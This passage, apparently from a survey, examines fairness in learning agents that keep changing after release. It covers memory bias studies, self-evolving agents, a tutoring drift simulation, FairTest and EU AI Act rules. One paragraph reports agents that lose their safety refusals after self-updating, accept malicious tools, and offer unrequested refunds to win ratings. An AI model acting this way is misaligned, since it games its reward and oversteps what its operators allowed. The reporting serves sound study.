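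The requirement applies to whole policies because single actions reveal too little about fairness. For example, if an agent can give a unit to only one of two people, the best maximin policy is to choose by coin toss, and seeing who received the unit once doesn't show whether the agent is fair.

The algorithm is called E4, for "equitable explicit explore exploit". Like Fair-E³, it adapts the E³ algorithm and divides states into known and unknown. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least there, instead of acting at random, and records the next state and what each person or group received. In a known state, the agent heads for an unknown one if it has a good enough chance of reaching one soon. Otherwise, it uses its records to compute the best policy for the current welfare function.

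The agent can keep using its records when the welfare function changes, because they show who gets what and contain no welfare scores. It only has to recalculate the best policy. An agent that had learned only how each action affects Gini welfare would have to learn again.

The agent also has to explore more widely than any one person would want. Suppose one action gives the first person a unit of reward, another gives the second person a unit, and a third gives each person two thirds of a unit. If the two people took turns exploring for their own benefit, neither would try the third action much, although it is best for maximin welfare.

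E4's limit on exploration is polynomial in every quantity, including 1/(1 − γ), while Fair-E³ can need exponentially many steps. This partly answers the question that Jabbari and colleagues left open, but E4 exempts exploratory actions from any fairness requirement. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that these actions could harm some groups unfairly. Ignoring constants, their formula gives a limit of about 14 billion exploratory actions for a problem with ten states, two actions, two groups, γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1, an error of up to a tenth of the highest possible return and 95% confidence.

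E4's guarantee applies only to welfare functions for which a small change in returns never causes a disproportionate change in welfare. Gini and maximin welfare meet this condition, but Nash welfare doesn't, because raising returns from (0, 100) to (1, 100) raises it from 0 to 10. The guarantee also requires the environment to stay the same, so E4 can handle a new definition of fairness but not a change such as a recession.

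A new standard also raises the question of whether past benefits count. Suppose one of two people starts with 2 units, and the agent then gives out one unit per round with γ = 0.9. A maximin policy calculated from the beginning gives that person 39% of the later units, so both people end up with a return of 5.5. If the agent replans after the head start, it splits the remaining units equally, and the first person stays ahead. E4 evaluates each policy from the current state onwards, so it excludes what people received under an earlier standard unless the state records it.

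### Reweighting a frozen policy

A company may want to follow a new standard without training its agent again. In their 2026 paper on adjusting policies after training, Siddique and colleagues leave the original policy frozen and change its action probabilities while it is in use. Let π(a | s) be the frozen policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and R a running total of what each person has received. The new probability is

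π′(a | s, R) = π(a | s) × exp(λQ(s, R, a)) / Z

Q is the expected gain in welfare from taking action a and then following the frozen policy. The number λ sets the strength of the adjustment, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a delivery agent goes to town 80% of the time and to the hills 20% of the time. The hills have had fewer deliveries, so going there scores 1 and going to town scores −1. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.29 for the town and 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 for the hills, so the agent now goes to the hills 65% of the time.

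Siddique and colleagues estimate Q with a separate neural network, a "critic" called QFair. They train it on recorded runs of the frozen policy, in which 10% of the actions are random, using changes in Gini welfare as the rewards. If the welfare function changed again, engineers could reuse the recordings but would have to recalculate the rewards and retrain the critic. In the experiments, the critic trained for half as many steps as the original policies.

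The table shows two of the three simulations. In one, an agent harvests four crops, and in the other it collects three kinds of resource in a maze with four rooms. Each crop or kind of resource stands for a person. The measure of inequality is the coefficient of variation, which here appears to be scaled so that 1 means one person gets everything.

| Agent, based on PPO | Crops: total | Inequality | Worst-off | Maze: total | Inequality | Worst-off |
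|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 700 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 290 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Frozen policy with QFair | 804 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 296 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Trained for Gini welfare from the start | 483 | 0.28 | 52 | 280 | 0.29 | 57 |

In the maze, QFair reduced inequality and slightly raised the total. The total rose more in the crop simulation. But the worst-off resource and the worst-off crop still got almost nothing, and one crop still provided 90% of the harvest. Training with PPO for Gini welfare from the start helped the worst-off much more, but the same approach with two other learning methods didn't help the worst-off crop either. QFair did better in the third simulation, where an agent managed sea otters and the abalone they eat. It protected the smaller population better than any other method.

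The formula multiplies the old probabilities, so an action that the frozen policy never takes keeps a probability of zero. For example, if a bank's frozen policy never lends to people with a score of 500, no value of λ will make it lend to them.

The mathematical guarantee also holds only close to the frozen policy. QFair estimates what will happen if the frozen policy takes over after the next action, but the adjusted policy keeps making different choices, so Siddique and colleagues maximise a lower bound on the improvement. In practice, they rescale the critic's scores in each state to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two actions, the scores then become 1 and −1 whether the difference in welfare is large or trivial, so the delivery agent would go to the hills 65% of the time in both cases.

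The critic also learns from the old environment. If a recession lowered repayment rates, a bank's critic would keep scoring loans by the old rates until somebody retrained it.

### Prejudice in long-term memory

Agents based on language models often store notes on past conversations and retrieve them later. Each new note can change the agent's decisions, even though the model's weights stay fixed. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prejudiced remarks by users affect an agent's later decisions about other people.

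Each agent had 100 conversations in which a simulated user asked academic questions. Another language model rewrote between 0 and 30% of the user's messages to express a prejudice, such as blaming a low-income colleague's missed deadline on a lack of discipline, while keeping the question the same. Every 20 conversations, Ma and colleagues tested the agent without letting it store the test.

The test, called the Decision-based Implicit Bias Benchmark, has 3,776 scenarios in nine domains: race, gender, income, age, nationality, religion, sexual orientation, disability and appearance. The versions of each scenario differ only in the person's group. The agent gives a score from 0 to 100, for example for expected salary or trustworthiness. The bias in a domain is the standard deviation of the groups' average scores:

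bias = √[((s₁ − s̄)² + … + (s_K − s̄)²) / K]

K is the number of groups, s₁ to s_K are their average scores, and s̄ is the mean of those averages. Before any conversations, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 gave people with high incomes an average score of 90.2, those with middle incomes 54.4 and those with low incomes 49.1, for a bias of 18.2.

Ma and colleagues combined six models with three memory systems. Over the 100 conversations, bias generally grew in the larger models with downloadable weights but stayed fairly flat in GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Bias also grew little in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, which they attribute to the model using context less. The table gives the average increase in bias across the nine domains after 80 conversations for two of the models, when 30% of the questions contained a prejudice. "Tagging" is the remedy described below.

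| Memory system | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 with tagging | Claude Haiku 3 | Claude Haiku 3 with tagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 5.65 | 2.55 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| LangMem | 2.31 | 1.05 | 2.43 | 1.10 |
| Letta | 1.72 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

DeepSeek's average bias before the conversations works out at about 7.2, so it rose by nearly 80% with Mem0. Ma and colleagues conclude that closed models are more stable than those with downloadable weights. But with LangMem, Claude's bias rose slightly more than DeepSeek's, so the memory system can matter as much as the model.

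Prejudice also appeared to spread. When users expressed only one kind, bias rose in 70% of the comparisons involving other domains. For example, remarks about poor people being unreliable often led to lower scores for racial minorities in hiring. Remarks about older workers had the opposite effect in several other domains, perhaps because they made the agent focus on efficiency. However, Ma and colleagues compared each agent with itself before any conversations, not with an agent that had been through 80 neutral conversations. Some of the increase may therefore come from having a memory at all, and random variation alone would produce increases in about half of the comparisons.

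Tagging uses a second language model, with no memory of its own, to check the notes for prejudice and attach a warning with the type of bias, its direction and a way to correct for it. Tagging cut the growth in bias by 43% to 55% with DeepSeek as the checker, but with Llama-3.2-3B, bias grew faster than without tagging in three of the six combinations. A fixed instruction to ignore prejudice had limited effects, partly because the agents overcompensated in favour of marginalised groups.

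Even with the better checker, bias kept growing at about half the original rate. The measure also counts a shift in favour of a disadvantaged group the same as a shift against it. And it counts every difference as unfair, including a difference by income in judgments of creditworthiness, which people who define fairness by merit might accept. Ma and colleagues show that prejudiced remarks in memory can bias an agent's other decisions, but they added the remarks on purpose, so their results don't show how often this happens with ordinary users.

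### A hiring agent that remembers its recruiter

An agent can also pick up a bias from what its user does. Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2026), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, simulated 1,000 recruiters with 10,000 job postings and gave an agent a memory of the candidates each recruiter had shortlisted. For a new request, the agent used this memory to write a search query and a job description, retrieve 20 candidates and rerank them.

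Recruiters focus most on the top of a list, so Gharat and colleagues gave the candidate at rank r a weight of 1/log₂(r + 1). Among 20 candidates, the first gets about 14% of the total attention and the last about 3%. The table shows men's share of attention before and after the final ranking.

| How the agent searched | Recruiter had shortlisted men | Recruiter had shortlisted women |
|---|---|---|
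| Without memory | 83% → 84% | 61% → 51% |
| Without memory, limited to ten men and ten women | 53% → 58% | 52% → 40% |
| With memory, but no gender field | 61% → 68% | 37% → 30% |
| With memory, including gender | 61% → 69% | 26% → 21% |
| With memory, after removing explicit gender words | 55% → 56% | 39% → 40% |

Only part of the difference between the two columns is due to memory. Even a search without memory gave men 83% of attention in one column and 61% in the other, probably because recruiters who had shortlisted men were more often hiring for occupations with many men. The second row is better evidence of memory's effect, because the search returned equal numbers of men and women and the final ranking then favoured whichever gender the recruiter had chosen before.

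Gharat and colleagues also counted how often a candidate ranked below less relevant candidates of the other gender, a test close to the rule against favouring worse applicants. With the full memory, the final ranking increased this count in 77% of cases. Removing explicit gender words reduced that share to 57%, but words such as "actress" and "husband" remained. They measured relevance by how similar a candidate's biography was to the name of the profession, a crude test of merit.

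The agent brought its results closer to the recruiters' earlier choices, which a recruiter might see as good service, but this would be a problem for candidates if those choices were unfair. Recruiters who choose from a skewed list would also add skewed choices to the memory, so the bias could grow with each search. Gharat and colleagues warn of this, but they compared stages within one search and didn't test the effect of repeated updates to the memory.

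### When weights, tools or procedures change

Some agents update more than their memory while in use. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, call this deployment-time self-evolution. If θ stands for the agent's weights and M for its stored memories and skills, an update after task t is

(θₜ, Mₜ) = U(θₜ₋₁, Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ)

where Hₜ is the record of all tasks and feedback so far, and U is the procedure that turns this record into a new version of the agent.

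Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied how such updates can go wrong without anyone attacking the agent. They tested changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which an agent or team carries out its steps). Models that trained themselves on tasks they had written became less safe on every benchmark shown, and tracking two of them over 200 training steps showed a gradual decline. After a programming agent stored lessons from three rounds of ordinary software tasks, its refusal rate for harmful programming requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Agents that built and reused their own tools introduced possible security flaws in over 76% of cases, and agents failed to reject malicious outside tools nearly 93% of the time.

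These figures measure safety and don't compare outcomes across groups of people. The study's closest result to fairness is a computer-use agent that refused harmful or biased instructions before it trained itself and carried them out afterwards. Shao and colleagues also describe a customer service agent that learned from its memory that refunds bring good ratings and began offering them to people who hadn't asked. Such an agent might learn to serve one group of customers worse if that group gave ratings less often, but the example doesn't show whether this happens.

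### A tutor that underestimates some students

In a tutoring system, a small error can affect the same student repeatedly. In *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 students over 100 exercises. All students started with abilities drawn from the same distribution. For the 20% who wrote in non-standard English, the grader marked some correct answers as wrong. The tutor followed fixed rules, but it updated its estimate of each student's ability after every answer and used that estimate to choose the next exercise.

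The tutor aims for exercises that a student will get right about half the time. If the grader rejects 5% of a student's correct answers, the tutor settles on exercises that she really gets right 52.6% of the time, because 0.526 × 0.95 = 0.5. She therefore gets easier work than a student of equal ability whose answers the grader marks correctly. In a simplified version of the model, exercises teach nothing once they are too easy. If q is a student's chance of success on the easiest exercise that still teaches her something, she stops learning when the grader's error rate reaches

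1 − 0.5/q

With the default settings, q is about 52.1%, so the threshold is only 4%. In the full simulation, learning slows gradually as exercises get easier, with no sharp cutoff. The table shows how much less ability the affected students had gained than the others by the end. "Extra tests" are the proposed remedy.

| Correct answers marked wrong | Simple estimator | Simple estimator with extra tests | Neural network estimator |
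|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.038 | 0.003 | −0.003 |
| 15% | 0.147 | 0.024 | 0.007 |
| 30% | 0.306 | 0.089 | 0.086 |

With the simple estimator and a 5% error rate, the affected students finished with an average ability of 0.884, compared with 0.922 for the others. The tutor underestimated both groups, but it underestimated the affected students more, putting their ability at 0.593 and the others' at 0.682. With a neural network as the estimator, the two groups learned equally well at the same error rate, but the tutor still underestimated the affected students and gave them easier work. The effect of the errors on learning therefore depends on the tutor's design.

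When a student's estimated ability stays well below that of most classmates for five exercises in a row, the remedy has the tutor give her an exercise slightly above her estimated level. If she passes, the tutor raises its estimate to at least the level of that exercise. The method doesn't need to know which group each student belongs to. It closed more of the gap than three standard exploration methods, one of which narrowed the gap mainly by making both groups learn less. But students failed about half of the extra tests, and in a version where they learned nothing for five exercises after a failed test, part of the gap remained. The remedy also works less well when most of the class is affected, because the affected students no longer stand out.

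Part of the improvement probably comes from correcting a poor estimator. Without grading errors, the neural network brought students to 0.979, compared with 0.922 for the simple estimator. At a 30% error rate, switching to the network reduced the gap about as much as the extra tests did.

Little evidence supports the 5% error rate. Kamalov and colleagues gave three small language models 40 correct answers, each written both in standard English and with typical second-language errors. One model rejected two of the second-language versions, and the other two rejected none.

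### What the evaluations leave out

Tan and colleagues judge an updating method by how much better the agent performs, on average, than a frozen copy of itself. This average can be positive even when the gap between groups of users grows. If 90% of users gain 0.10 from the updates and the other 10% lose 0.30, the average gain is 0.06, but the gap between the two groups has grown by 0.40.

In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) break down an agent's average performance by kind of task rather than by group of people. After every 50 tasks, they test the agent on each kind separately to see whether learning one makes it worse at others. One method, GEPA, rewrites the agent's instructions. It raised accuracy by 15.5 percentage points on tasks where users had left out necessary details, as the agent learned to ask for them. When the agent then trained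 on tasks where asking was unnecessary, it lost 13 of those points.

If people who write in a second language leave out details more often, such an update would make the agent less useful to them. The same kind of test could detect this by keeping a separate set of requests from each group of people. With accuracy A(t, g) for group g after t updates, the growth in the gap is

[A(t, group B) − A(t, group A)] − [A(0, group B) − A(0, group A)]

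Ma and colleagues measure differences between groups as memory grows, and Kamalov and colleagues measure them as a tutor updates its estimates. The evaluations described here of changing weights, tools and procedures do not measure group differences. Measuring accuracy alone might also miss unfairness in what the agent does for people, such as whom it offers a refund.

### A guarantee for the updates

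For an agent that keeps changing, a fairness guarantee would have to cover the updating procedure and not just one version. If G(t) is the gap between groups that the agent would produce after t updates, the guarantee might take the form

Pr(G(t) ≤ ε after every update) ≥ 1 − δ

One way to achieve this is to limit how much the agent's decisions may change. Suppose the bank with ten rounds per customer has a gap of 0.2 loans and is allowed a gap of at most 1. By the formula at the start of this section, all its updates together may change at most 0.8/110, or about 0.7%, of decisions in any situation. Over 100 updates, that averages less than 0.01% each, which is too little for the agent to learn much. A useful guarantee would therefore have to be based on an estimate of each update's effect on the gap, so that large changes are allowed when they treat the groups fairly.

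Estimates of whether an update is fair can be wrong, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of updates. If each estimate independently has a 5% chance of missing an unfair update, the chance of missing at least one of 20 unfair updates is 64%. The permitted error probability δ therefore has to cover the whole series of updates.

The guarantee should also limit the total harm along the way. One possible measure is

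Σ max(0, G(t) − ε)

which adds up every violation and, unlike the measure of Yin and colleagues, doesn't let a fairer version later cancel an earlier one.

Some learning algorithms, such as E4 and one by Satija and colleagues, have guarantees that cover every policy they commit to. But the proofs depend on the algorithms' exact update rules and on an environment that has a limited number of states and doesn't change how it works. An agent that rewrites its own memory or tools in ordinary language has no update rule that anyone can analyse in the same way.

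A designer could instead prove a fairness guarantee for a filter that checks each update, however the agent produced it. The filter would keep the old version unless the data showed, with enough confidence, that the new version's gap was within the limit. Satija and colleagues' algorithm does something similar when it returns to its starting policy for lack of data. This approach works only if the old version is still fair, and it could become unfair because of drift that the agent didn't cause or a change in who applies. If the filter lets a bad update through, going back to the old version won't bring back the people who stopped applying in the meantime.

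## Testing and regulating agents that keep changing

An agent that keeps changing needs repeated fairness checks unless someone can prove that every future version will be fair. An audit before release examines only one version in one environment. Even a model that doesn't change needs later checks, because its fairness can shift with the environment. In Cook County, property valuations became more or less fair as market prices moved, although the official values stayed fixed. An agent that rewrites its own memory or tools may differ from the audited version within a day.

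### What to check after release

The data a bank needs depend on what might have changed:

| Possible change | Data for the check | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has new weights, memories or tools | A fixed set of test cases from each group | Before the new version makes real decisions |
| Different people apply | Numbers of applications and approvals in each group | At regular intervals, even if the agent is the same |
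| People repay more or less often | Recent repayments, including those from a few random approvals | As repayments and defaults come in |
| Loans and refusals affect people's later lives | Scores or incomes of both approved and refused applicants | Over the full term of the loans |

A fixed test set shows whether an update has changed the agent's decisions, but not whether a group has stopped applying. Recent applications reflect both kinds of change. To separate them, the bank can run the old and new versions on the same recent applicants. If the agent has a memory, the bank should test a copy so that the original doesn't store the test cases.

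How often a check is worth making depends largely on the size of the smallest group. Suppose a bank approves about half of its applicants and wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of five percentage points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 1,570 applicants from each group. If the smaller group submits 200 applications a month, this takes nearly eight months. An agent that updates daily will have gone through about 240 versions by then, so the result is an average over all of them. Testing more often also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a fair agent is tested monthly for a year, there is a 46% chance that at least one test will wrongly find a gap.

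### Searching for unfair runs

Random tests can miss rare failures. *FairTest*, which Xiaotong Wang and Xuan Xie published in September 2026, describes a program that searches for runs in which a trained team of agents shares its rewards unequally. The program scores each run with Jain's index, which Paliskara and colleagues also used. For three agents, the index ranges from 0.33 to 1 (perfect equality), and it is 0.67 when two agents share equally and the third gets nothing. A run counts as a failure if its score is at or below a threshold, which is 0.80 in two of the tasks and 0.67 in the third. Wang and Xie chose thresholds that would capture clearly unfair runs without being met too often in random runs, so they are practical cut-offs and not ethical limits.

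The search has three rounds, each with these steps:

1. The program generates 7,500 random runs of the trained team.
2. It gives each run two scores. A classifier estimates the probability that the run is fair, using the agents' rewards and a simplified record of their Q-values. The other score measures how close the agents were to choosing differently, since a small disturbance could then change who gets what.
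3. It keeps 1,500 runs, favouring those with low predicted fairness and high uncertainty.
4. It makes variants of these runs. "Mutation" goes back to a random moment, slightly changes the agents' positions and speeds, and lets the team continue from there. "Crossover" joins the start of one run to the end of another, at a point where the team is in a similar situation in both.
5. It selects the most promising variants and repeats the process for three generations.

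Crossover can produce a sequence that could never happen, so the program counts a failure only after it has actually run the case.

Wang and Xie tested teams of three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks, collect food or chase prey. They trained the teams with IQL, in which each agent learns Q-values separately, and QMIX, which combines the agents' Q-values during training. The comparison included random testing and three earlier programs: GMT, which generates unfamiliar starting positions; MASTest, which searches for varied team behaviour; and STARLA, which does a similar search for single agents. The table gives the average number of failures each testing method found over ten trials.

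| Task and training method | Random | GMT | MASTest | STARLA | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, IQL | 84 | 546 | 1 | 39 | 1,127 |
| Landmarks, QMIX | 96 | 736 | 35 | 44 | 1,055 |
| Food, IQL | 4,702 | 6,576 | 4,323 | 2,304 | 20,592 |
| Food, QMIX | 4,707 | 6,369 | 4,040 | 1,555 | 19,403 |
| Prey, IQL | 883 | 499 | 50 | 202 | 4,523 |
| Prey, QMIX | 433 | 273 | 47 | 238 | 1,931 |

FairTest found the most failures every time, on average 221% more than the best alternative. But some of this lead may come from extra runs. Every method was supposed to have a budget of 18,000 runs, yet FairTest found more than 18,000 failures in the food task, and its three initial pools alone add up to 22,500 runs. *FairTest* doesn't explain the discrepancy.

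Most of the rest comes from the filter in step 3. Without it, the search found 1,046 failures in the prey task with IQL and 469 with QMIX, not many more than random testing did. The classifier behind the filter is almost perfectly accurate, but this is less impressive because its inputs include the rewards that determine Jain's index. In three of the six comparisons, GMT's failures covered a wider range of situations than FairTest's.

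An auditor would also want the random results, because FairTest looks for bad cases and its counts don't measure how often unfairness would occur in normal use. The random results suggest that about 0.5% of ordinary runs are unfair in the landmark task and 26% in the food task.

Wang and Xie define bias as a systematic deviation in the data or algorithm that skews decisions towards certain groups, and unfairness as the unequal outcome. But the program measures only the outcome of each run, which can be misleading. If three agents take turns getting nothing while the other two get 1 each, every run scores 0.67 and fails, although their totals are equal after three runs. If the same agent always gets 8 while the others get 10, every run scores 0.99 and passes. To detect this kind of bias, a tester would have to compare each agent's average over many runs.

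The program tests a fixed team before release. After an update, a tester could quickly replay the failures already found, but would also need to search for new ones because the new version may fail in different situations.

### Reward Reports

Later test results are hard to interpret unless somebody has recorded what the agent was meant to do and how it has changed since. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed a document for this purpose, building on model cards, which describe trained models, and datasheets, which describe datasets. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, explain the six parts of a Reward Report:

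- system details, including where the developer will use the system
- its goals, and why machine learning is a suitable way to pursue them
- how it may affect different people and institutions
- how it works technically
- how the developer has evaluated it
- plans for maintenance, followed by a log of changes

The developer keeps updating the report through its log while the system is in use. The report should also cover three kinds of feedback, which Lambert and colleagues illustrate with a thermostat. Turning on the heating when the room is cold is control feedback. Learning from past temperatures to heat differently in winter is behavioural feedback. Exogenous feedback is the wider reaction to the system, such as people wearing different clothes because the house is warmer. Developers can't fully predict exogenous feedback, which is one reason to record how the surroundings change.

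The report would also show some of a bank's design choices. Lambert and colleagues warn that a system can ignore harms that fall beyond its time horizon. A lending agent that plans one year ahead, for example, would ignore defaults in year three. If the bank had to write down the horizon and the number of applications it expected from each group, an outsider could later see that it had left out those defaults, or that one group had stopped applying.

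It is unclear whether any company uses Reward Reports for a system in operation. Lambert and colleagues wrote their examples themselves, for the film recommender MovieLens, DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero and a hypothetical self-driving policy for merging traffic. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) presents Reward Reports as an example of documentation that continues after release, but this does not show that companies use them. A written log suits an agent that is updated monthly better than one that changes after every conversation. For an agent that changes that often, the developer would have to describe the updating procedure and let software record the individual changes.

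### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including those used for credit assessment and employment, according to the National Law Review. *Article 15*, published online by the European Commission, requires these systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Under paragraph 4, developers of systems that continue to learn after release must also guard against feedback loops, described as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". They must prevent these loops or, failing that, reduce the risk of them "as far as possible", and address any that arise with "appropriate mitigation measures".

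This clearly covers a bank that wrongly refuses a group and then retrains only on the loans it made. It probably also covers a learning agent whose refusals discourage people from applying, because this changes the agent's future input. The duty about feedback loops doesn't apply to a model that has stopped learning, even though a lender with a fixed cutoff can widen the gap between groups. But paragraph 4 more generally requires systems, including such models, to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people.

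Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't define bias or set a maximum gap between groups. Whether it is biased to approve or to refuse a weaker applicant from a poorer group could therefore depend on whether someone judges fairness by merit or by equal outcomes. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies further legal problems with the article's rules on robustness and cybersecurity.

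As of December 2026, these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The regulation didn't change the wording of Article 15(4).

High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that releases a learning agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for some time. It may also be hard to tell when the exemption ends, because without an earlier assessment under the Act there will be no agreed baseline for judging how far the agent has changed.

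### Changes planned in advance

Before release, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, adds that the original assessment must have covered these changes.

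*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) shows how hard this rule can be to apply. (The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.) In one example, a retailer regularly retrains its hiring system on the past twelve months of applications, and the system's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated, so providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question in June 2026.

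Systems can also cause harm in combination when nobody has substantially modified any of them. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert staff afterwards. An update that stays within the first system's plan makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the second system now receives risk scores with a different meaning, so its alerts may get worse even though it hasn't changed.

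US law has a similar exception for medical devices, with more outside control. Since the end of 2022, the Food and Drug Administration has had explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will test and introduce them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application. In the EU, by contrast, a provider of lending or hiring software carries out its own conformity assessment, without an independent body. A bank that builds its own agent can therefore write the plan and also judge whether it is good enough. (EU medical devices follow the assessment procedures in their own legislation, which can involve an independent body.)

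### Whether existing methods are enough

Reducing a risk "as far as possible" doesn't require proof that an agent will always be fair. A bank that retrains a conventional model every month could make a reasonable case that it meets this standard using existing methods. It could approve a few applicants at random to limit the effect of its past refusals, test each new version on fixed cases from each group, and keep the old version if the gap between groups were too large. Its plan could specify the data, the test and the largest permitted gap in advance.

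If the plan allows each monthly version to have a gap one percentage point larger than the last, the gap could grow by 12 points in a year. The bank should therefore compare every version with the one in the original assessment, or set a fixed limit on the gap.

Checking for bias often requires sensitive data such as ethnicity. The 2026 regulation allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data for this purpose if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be effective. It extends this permission to the organisations that use these systems, and mentions cases where outputs influence future inputs. But both must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. This could make it difficult to test long-run outcomes, which requires following the same borrowers for the full term of a 30-year loan. The Commission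 must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties for lenders begin.

An agent that rewrites its own memory, tools or instructions is much harder to fit into these rules. The provider can't list the changes in advance, and a plan that allows the agent to "improve its procedures" would cover almost anything. The provider could instead promise that every change will pass a fairness test before taking effect, but it isn't clear that limiting the results counts as determining the changes. Schnurr also points out that general-purpose agents may start doing high-risk work, such as screening job applicants, without anyone having deployed them for it.

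For now, the safest way to comply would be to stop the agent from learning while it makes real decisions. The provider could collect the agent's proposed changes, test them together and release a new version every few months. This would make the agent slower to respond to a recession or correct its mistakes, and the provider would still have to watch for changes in the population between releases.
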